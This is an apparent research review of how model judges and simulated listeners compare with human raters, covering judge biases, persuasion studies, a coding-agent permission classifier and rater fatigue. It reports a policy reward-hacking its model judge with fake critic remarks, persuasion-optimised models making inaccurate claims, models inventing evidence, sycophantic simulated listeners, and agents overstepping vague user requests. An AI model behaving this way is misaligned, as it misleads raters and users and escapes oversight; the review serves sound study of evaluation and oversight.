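Research on model judges has mostly used lists of biases that resemble human ones. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six models for 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers, invented citations and emotional wording. They automatically changed one feature of an answer or instruction and checked whether the verdict changed. They avoided human evaluators, partly because of their cost and subjectivity. This made a large test practical, but it also meant that biases with human-sounding names, such as deference to authority, were not measured in people on the same material.

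In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and a model judge compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories by non-reasoning models. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. The model judge, which combined several configurations, preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. For one pair of DeepSeek models, people leaned towards the non-reasoning model's stories, while the judge chose the reasoning model's 95% of the time.

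The same kind of judge had agreed well with people in an earlier study, but that agreement did not carry over to stories by stronger models. No gold label exists for a story's psychological depth, so the result can't show that the judge was wrong, but it does show a strong preference that people mostly lacked. A developer who used this judge as a reward would push a model towards a writing style that many readers don't prefer.

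A model judge can also lack a human weakness because it is never shown what causes it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked on three tasks with one of six chatbots. They first read a page that described the chatbot accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. People told that the chatbot was a stronger model started with a higher opinion of it, and using it narrowed the difference but did not close it. Changes in people's opinions depended on whether the chatbot had met their expectations, not on the quality of the finished work.

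GPT-5 scored that finished work, and its scores rose with the chatbot's real ability regardless of the description. But the people rated the chatbot after reading the description, while GPT-5 rated the work, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 resists advertising. To compare them, Morabito and colleagues would have had to give GPT-5 the same description and ask it the same questions. Model judges may well respond to reputation too, since one of the biases listed by Ye and colleagues involves judges that know which model wrote an answer.

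### A model that learned its judge's errors

Errors that only the model judge makes matter most when its verdicts are used as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses a model judge where RLHF uses human ratings. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

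The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. The trained model learned to add remarks written as if the judge or a critic had made them. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. A person marking mathematics would probably find such remarks odd, so this is likely an error that only model judges make, although nobody showed the solutions to people. Other habits, such as an authoritative tone or a claim that the problem was faulty, might also sway a hurried person.

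The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its parameters never changed, so the solutions must have led it to check less.

Adding a critic reduced the problem. The same model acted as both the solver and the critic that attacked its solutions, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training rewarded truly correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, which is more useful to a developer who has no correct answers to check against and can't tell when to stop training.

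The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it won almost every time by writing long attacks, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Verbosity also had the largest estimated effect on people in the detective debates, though the effect was not statistically significant. People and model judges may plausibly share this weakness, but the evidence is much stronger for models.

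The failure without a critic may not mean that human ratings would fail too, because people would probably not have rewarded the most common trick. The critic's success is also hard to extend to human judges. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters to win but used no human judges. Carro and colleagues had people judge the debates but did not train the debaters. Neither experiment can show whether people would still benefit from debates between models trained at length to persuade them.

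### Mistakes that models have in common

As the comparison of more than 350 models suggested, a judge from another company may not give an independent verdict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Simply counting agreement would be misleading, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

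similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. If they instead agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For questions with more options, the full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how much probability it gives to each option.

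Nine model judges then marked written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other families.

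A person who holds the same misconception would accept the same wrong answer, so the mechanism isn't unique to models. Goel and colleagues compare it to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. But people and models learn from different experience, and a person may reject a mistake that is common among models. Replacing that person with a model judge removes some of this independent check. Like the larger comparison, the study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

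Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't restore independence. Carro and colleagues put three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and divided true and false beliefs almost equally among them. The larger panels were not significantly more accurate. In panels of three, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance. But discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models from several companies. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

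## Persuasion experiments with people and with simulated people

An answer that misleads a rater has persuaded them of something false, so persuasion experiments are directly relevant to how people rate models. These experiments usually measure opinion change by asking a person how strongly they agree with a claim before and after they read or hear a case for one side. Researchers now often replace the person with a simulated listener, a language model that plays someone whose opinion might change. As with other uses of models in place of human raters, the results apply to people only if the model responds to the same arguments as they do.

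### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind with people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. One of 19 models then argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, and the participants rated the statements again. A typical conversation took seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so that they would not mistake ordinary drift between two answers for an effect of the model.

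The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. They asked the models for facts and evidence, compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently, and used a reward model to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn (best-of-n sampling). The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion.

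| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for facts and evidence | +2.3, averaged across models | −16, for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

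The three methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The fourth made them more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

The middle column had to come from people because it measures changes in their opinions. The last column required fact-checking 466,769 claims made by the models, far too many for professionals to check by hand. The researchers therefore used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also scored, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. A model judge was a reasonable substitute for people for fact-checking, but it could not have shown that the less accurate versions were also more persuasive.

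The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted persuasion much better. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

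People talking to a model for nine minutes can't check many facts. When prompted for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, so each participant saw roughly nine or more inaccurate claims. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten claims per conversation, and 78% were accurate, so participants saw about two inaccurate claims at most. A judge with web search could check all of these claims, so it would probably give lower scores to the conversations that persuaded people most.

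The opinions were political and had no gold label, so a changed opinion is not in itself a mistake. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The study shows that optimising models to change people's minds can make the models' claims less accurate, but it doesn't measure how often people came to believe a particular falsehood.

### Misleading people who earn money for being right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for each correct answer in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

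People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a paid human did. Some would have chosen it without persuasion, so the gap of about ten points is more informative than either figure. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, Claude's advantage was only 3.5 points. But people already followed the human persuaders 85% of the time in those cases, which left little room for a larger advantage.

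Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. People seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable and become more careful. A model judge that starts afresh with each output can't learn this way, so it may lack this human defence as well as human weaknesses. Analysis of the chats suggests that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction, but the researchers did not vary conviction separately.

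### Replies that changed someone's mind

In both of these experiments, the listeners were people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) instead tested models on replies whose effect on a real person was already known. The replies came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The dataset contained 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta and one that had not. Eight models played the role of the poster, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed their view.

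The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' measure of shared mistakes. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Exactly half of these replies had succeeded, so tossing a coin or always answering "yes" would match the posters 50% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, matched them 58.9% of the time, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, the worst, matched them about 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.079. Values up to 0.2 are commonly described as "slight" agreement.

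The models' error rates were similar, but their errors went in different directions. Going by the published figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all replies and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20% when it had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in because it faces the argument directly, a form of sycophancy.

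An experimenter could make a simulated listener gullible or stubborn by changing the model or prompt. Neither listener would give a usable estimate of how often people accept a bad argument.

The kappa may also be low because the models had no information about the poster beyond the post itself. A stranger with the same information might also have trouble predicting whether a reply would change the poster's mind. The researchers did not recruit people to make these predictions, so there is no human score to compare with 58.9%. Some of the labels are also uncertain, since a reply that earned no delta at first may have persuaded the poster later in the conversation. The models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) more than with the posters, which suggests that they share tendencies in judging replies that the posters lacked.

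Comparing what makes replies succeed gives better evidence about those habits. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies with more new content, measured by how few words they shared with the original post, were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to persuade models (0.91). A model judge might therefore undervalue an argument that persuades people by raising something they had not considered.

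### Emotional appeals and assertive wording

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility, and many replies used more than one. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded the posters 41.67% of the time and the models 24.34% of the time on average. This was the largest gap between people and models for any combination of appeals.

The gap between people and models rests on only about 60 purely emotional replies, 1.0% of the set, of which about 25 succeeded. With so few replies, the true success rate with people could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. The models' average falls outside that range, but this gap was the largest of several, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate its size. The labels are also imperfect, as two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.66 when they labelled a sample of replies by hand. These 60 replies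 can't settle whether people are more susceptible to emotional appeals than models are, but an experiment with several hundred could.

Even with people, purely emotional replies did worse than the average reply, which succeeded 50% of the time by design. Replies that combined emotion with reason and credibility did best, persuading people 57% of the time and models 66%, so the models didn't reject an argument just because it contained an emotional appeal.

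Assertive wording, measured by words such as "certainly" and "nothing", was associated with success among people but not among models. The association among people was small, with an odds ratio of 1.07 (enough to raise a 50% chance of success to about 52%), compared with 1.01 for models. Chen and colleagues analysed people and models separately and didn't test whether the two odds ratios differ. Posters who wrote assertive replies may also have had better arguments. Controlled tests of confident wording, including EMBER, gave mixed results for model judges.

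People, too, sometimes find logical arguments more persuasive than emotional ones. In April 2024, Anthropic published a study with 3,832 participants and 56 claims about issues on which few people have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated it again. Arguments built on logic and evidence were more persuasive than rhetorical and emotional ones. The model wrote the most persuasive arguments when its prompt allowed it to invent facts and sources.

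Similarly, in the political experiments, models persuaded people more when asked to give facts and evidence than when asked to tell stories. Two other psychological strategies, including moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies might work better when a person uses them, because people may see AI as less empathetic.

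For an experiment on misleading answers, invented evidence therefore matters more than emotional language, and it also misled the rater in the open-access example. Whether a model judge shares this weakness depends largely on whether it can check the evidence. Invented citations misled model judges that had no search tool, but the fact-checking model in the political experiments could look claims up.

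### Simulating 391 people one at a time

The forum data contained almost nothing about the people who wrote the posts. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected this kind of information from 391 people in the UK for *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Participants gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

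Six models then simulated every participant individually. Each model received the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and answers to a personality questionnaire, along with the same three comments. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a clear average bias in its predicted final opinions.

Large individual errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini's predictions differed from people's final opinions by only 0.01 points on average, but a typical prediction was wrong by 0.82 points on the five-point scale. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was typically wrong by 0.64 points. A researcher who compared only the averages would have chosen GPT-5-Mini as the better substitute.

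The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, who usually kept theirs, but the changes tended to be smaller. The models also gave too many neutral answers and, for the most part, too few extreme ones. If an experiment counted any change of opinion as successful persuasion, the models would seem easier to persuade than people, but if it counted only large changes, they could seem harder to persuade.

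The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the simulated one was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. This is partly because people disagreed so much that there was little shared ranking to predict. The models' rankings were much more alike, whichever person they were simulating. Replacing a varied group of raters with these simulations would remove much of the disagreement that lets individual errors cancel out.

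Starting opinions were essential to the predictions. When the models had to guess them from the other information, all six got the distribution wrong, and their predictions of final opinions became biased as well. Leaving out demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models on which Pohl and colleagues tested this. A simulated rater described only as, say, a 35-year-old teacher may therefore be no closer to a real teacher than a model without that description.

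Some models also responded to wording that had no effect on how people changed their minds. Half of the participants saw a statement supporting a universal basic income, and half saw one opposing it. People's support fell by about 0.4 points in both groups after they read the comments. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, support fell by 0.54 points with the supportive statement and by 0.05 with the opposing one. This is a model-only error, and a researcher without the human data could easily have mistaken it for a finding about people.

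### What each study counts as agreement

For its 2024 study, Anthropic also tried having models assess persuasiveness much as people had, by measuring shifts in the models' views. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human scores. The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the practical understanding of social situations needed to judge persuasion.

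A preference for the models' own writing can't explain the poor agreement in the forum results, because people wrote the replies and the collection dates from 2016. Excessive agreement could explain the results for Gemini, which accepted most replies when playing the poster, but not for GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o-mini, which rejected too many. A lack of social understanding remains possible, though neither study tests it directly.

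*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement. In its automated test, one model argues for a claim and another reports its support on a five-point scale before, during and after the conversation. The final score divides the change in support by the largest change possible, so moving from 2 to 4 scores two-thirds. The researchers compared the test with human results in two ways.

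The first comparison used Anthropic's human data. In both studies, Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive of three Claude models, followed by Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so this match is modest evidence, and Bozdag and colleagues call it preliminary. In the second comparison, 12 graduate students read 125 conversations and judged the simulated listener's position from its messages. Their judgments matched the listener's reports 76% of the time (kappa 0.63). This shows that the listener's reports fit its messages, but the students did not say whether the arguments would have persuaded them.

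An appendix to the same paper contains a test much closer to replacing human raters with models. The researchers used Anthropic's human data to pair arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's opinions more than the other. Three models picked the more persuasive argument 49% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only three people had rated each argument, so some of the labels were probably wrong. But the models still scored about 55% when the researchers kept only pairs with a difference of more than one point.

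Other studies compare which texts people and models prefer. In *MA²P* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and two master's students compared the replies of persuasive systems. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.55, which gives partial credit for near misses. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), GPT-4o chose the better of two short justifications for an argument and matched 77% of 211 human verdicts.

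| Study | Human data | Task for the model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bozdag and colleagues | Students' reading of a simulated listener's position | Report its own position | 76%, kappa 0.63 |
| Bozdag and colleagues | Opinion change caused by three Claude models | Change its own opinion | Same order of the three |
| Bozdag and colleagues | Which of two arguments changed opinions more | Pick the more persuasive | 49–55% |
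| Dementaviciute and colleagues | Which of two justifications is better | Pick the better one | 77%, kappa 0.62 |
| *MA²P* | Which of two persuasive replies is better | Pick the better one | Weighted kappa 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a reply changed the poster's view | Decide while playing the poster | 54–59%, kappa 0.08–0.18 |
| Pohl and colleagues | Ranking of three comments | Rank them while playing the person | Correlation −0.04 to 0.02 |

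Models agreed fairly well with people about the quality of a text or the position it expressed, but poorly about which text had changed someone's mind. Different models, topics and participants may explain some of this contrast, but the evidence does not support using agreement on quality as proof that a model can stand in for a person being persuaded.

### Automated tests that disagree with one another

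Even tests that use simulated listeners give conflicting results. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests of persuasion and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first in at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25, where 1 means the same order. For the five most capable models, the average correlation was zero.

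Some of the disagreement comes from models that decline to persuade. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of five tests of honest persuasion, but it refused every round of a game that required it to trick a listener into saying a codeword. In a test that asked for arguments for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts. When it argued for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A model may therefore score low on such a test because of its safeguards, even if it is good at misleading people.

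In the version adapted from Bozdag and colleagues' test, the ranking of persuaders correlated at 0.90 with their scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. The matching order of the three Claude models may therefore reflect their general ability more than any similarity between simulated and human listeners.

Within a single test, the ranking of persuaders depended less on which model played the listener. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener in two tests, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.77 and 0.83. Simulated listeners may therefore be useful for ranking persuaders on a given task. They are much less suitable for estimating a human false positive rate, since the forum study found acceptance rates from 33% to 80% for the same replies.

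Training on human data may help models predict what persuades people. Bozdag and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs of arguments written by GPT-4o-mini, with one argument in each pair meant to be more persuasive. The reward model picked the argument that had persuaded people more only 47% of the time. The reward model in the political experiments was trained on records of real people changing their minds, and it chose replies that persuaded new participants more. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the amount of data and the use of conversation, so the source of the data may not fully explain the different results. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) takes another approach, giving a simulated listener explicit probabilities to update at each turn.

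## Records of people at work: tired reviewers and approving users

Most people in the persuasion experiments made a few judgments in one short sitting. Professional raters work for hours, and people who use AI products approve answers and actions all day while doing other work. Records of this work are less controlled than experiments, but they give some evidence about fatigue and about what happens when users' approval shapes a model.

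### A dangerous command hidden in a coding session

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. The classifier is a language model with instructions about which actions to block, so auto mode replaces a human reviewer with a model in a working product.

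Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that compared how often people and a classifier blocked dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Once in each session, the organisers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones.

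| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The classifier missed 4% of the commands that the testers caught and 12% of those the testers missed, so some commands were probably easier for both to catch.

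Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the organisers chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group. If the people who reached a fiftieth prompt were mostly those who clicked quickly, they might have been less likely to block the command at any point in the session.

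Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, when they had little reason to be tired.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. In its post, the company announces that auto mode will become the default for most subscribers, and it promotes the longer uninterrupted work that auto mode allows. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. The test may also have made people look careless, since a tester in a disposable environment risks little by approving a bad command.

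The classifier also did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. That post said auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the August post still recommends such review.

The August post also compares real sessions that the company's safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. A model graded the harm, and if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm the classifier let through.

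### Tiredness, habit and justified trust

The vigilance decrement is psychologists' term for a decline in detection during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people became less likely to notice brief targets the longer they worked.

A falling detection rate can have two causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may tell them apart as well as before but demand stronger evidence before they respond. Sensitivity is usually measured like this:

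sensitivity = z(share of dangerous commands blocked) − z(share of safe commands blocked)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose testers early in a session block 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.93. Later they block 5% of dangerous commands. If they still block 3% of safe ones, their sensitivity has fallen to 0.24, and they can barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they block only 0.5% of safe ones, their sensitivity is still 0.93, and they have only become more reluctant to block anything.

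Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked, so its test can't show whether they became worse at telling unsafe commands from safe ones or more reluctant to block any command. Rest might restore lost sensitivity. Greater reluctance to block could be a habit, or a reasonable response to 50 harmless prompts in a row.

Records of ordinary use are also ambiguous. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though this may only mean that they want something different. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

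Interviews suggest some of the reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee, who read and approved each request by hand, called the work "exhausting". Another said there were too many requests to go through them all.

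These are self-reports, and people may not notice or admit how little they read. The answers also mix fatigue with familiarity, since some interviewees gave an agent more freedom after good experiences with it, which can be sensible. Still, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers' record on clearly dangerous commands suggests that people often fail to do this in practice.

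### Approving a command is not rating an answer

A user asked to approve a command usually wants the work to continue, and every rejection delays it, whereas a paid rater gains nothing when one answer beats another. Dangerous commands are also rare, so a user who approves everything will nearly always be right. A rater comparing two answers has to choose one each time, so a tired rater might instead use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

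The standard of correctness also differs, because whether a command is acceptable depends partly on what the user meant to authorise, and the user knows that best. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history. An attentive user probably wouldn't make that mistake about their own request. So the 13.6% figure doesn't estimate how often tired raters accept wrong answers, and the classifier's 89% doesn't estimate how well a model would judge those answers.

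People can also do much better at approving actions than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

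The descriptions were in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Participants also disagreed about what was unwanted. They blocked public posts about the user's travels 79% of the time, but an unrequested call to the airport only 12% of the time, perhaps because they thought the call was useful.

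In a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each action first and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. A third group set general rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they saw, so fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here. The comparison with the third group is less reliable, because Yan recruited some of its members later without random assignment, and their own rules determined which actions they saw.

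### Longer runs of the same label

Labelling data is closer to rating a model's answers, because a labeller works through a long list of items and has no project to finish. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label that three students gave to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge.

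Agreement among the three students, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also repeated the same label in longer runs, which averaged 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

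The runs are limited evidence of lost attention, because their length also depends on the mix of tweets. In the finished dataset, about 42% of tweets are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. If the tweets came in random order, an attentive labeller would give the same label twice in a row about 38% of the time, and the average run would be 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. A modest shift towards neutral and negative tweets could push this average above 1.8 without any loss of attention. To rule that out, the researchers would need to compare each batch's runs with the length expected from its own mix of labels.

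The fall in agreement may have other causes. The later batches coincided with deadlines and tests at the students' university, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and interpretations. The high agreement might also mean they sometimes worked side by side and talked. Speed did not predict agreement, although the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine.

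Other studies also suggest that people can work faster without doing worse work. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts moderators should review first. Their average time fell from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the fifteenth, which the researchers attribute to learning.

Some raters show no decline. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021), 37 people followed written directions through virtual buildings, and their performance stayed steady over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked annoying phrasing in research papers. One used the "annoying" label more often in the second batch, but the rate was steady within each batch. Since this person labelled the batches on different days, the change looks more like a shift in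 their standard for what counts as annoying than growing tiredness.

### Little direct evidence from preference labels

Studies that measure fatigue while people compare models' answers are harder to find. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when raters chose the better answer, and by 0.03 per hour with Du's own method, in which raters also express doubt. Each method had only five raters, and Du doesn't define the quality measure. A decline over time is plausible, but these numbers can't support a general estimate of its size.

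Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, say that public evidence of strain among raters comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Public datasets rarely record breaks, workload or time on task, so outside researchers often can't look for fatigue in them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, and they propose a plan for testing this hypothesis.

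Their calculation shows why more labels wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. Across all labels, the preference shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, however many labels the company collects. In the Bradley-Terry model, the favoured answer then scores ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, higher than an equally good alternative.

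Training can then enlarge the effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The odds rise by about 13% if λ is 1 and more than triple if λ is 0.1.

Fatigue could also make raters choose at random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, simulated random errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably not notice. As the errors increased, the reward model's scores became more closely tied to answer length. Tired raters might therefore produce a reward that favours long answers, even if they have no such preference themselves.

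Wu also had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In four of each person's 20 or so comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. This resembles the testers' failure to notice dangerous commands, and the task was short, so people can be very inattentive without working a long shift. However, they saw the swapped answer only after choosing, so missing the swap doesn't mean they chose carelessly.

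### How a model judge's attention can vary

In a related test, Wu told 15 model judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Unlike the people in the experiment, the judges could reread the conversation. When Wu removed the judges' written reasoning from it, one model's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Having a written record therefore kept some judges from making this mistake, although most of them gave up their choices when the experimenter openly pressed them to change.

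A model judge doesn't tire as people do. Its parameters stay the same between verdicts, and most experiments start a new conversation for each item, so the number of items it has already judged should not affect the next verdict. In such experiments, fatigue is therefore a weakness only of human evaluators, however large or small its effect on them.

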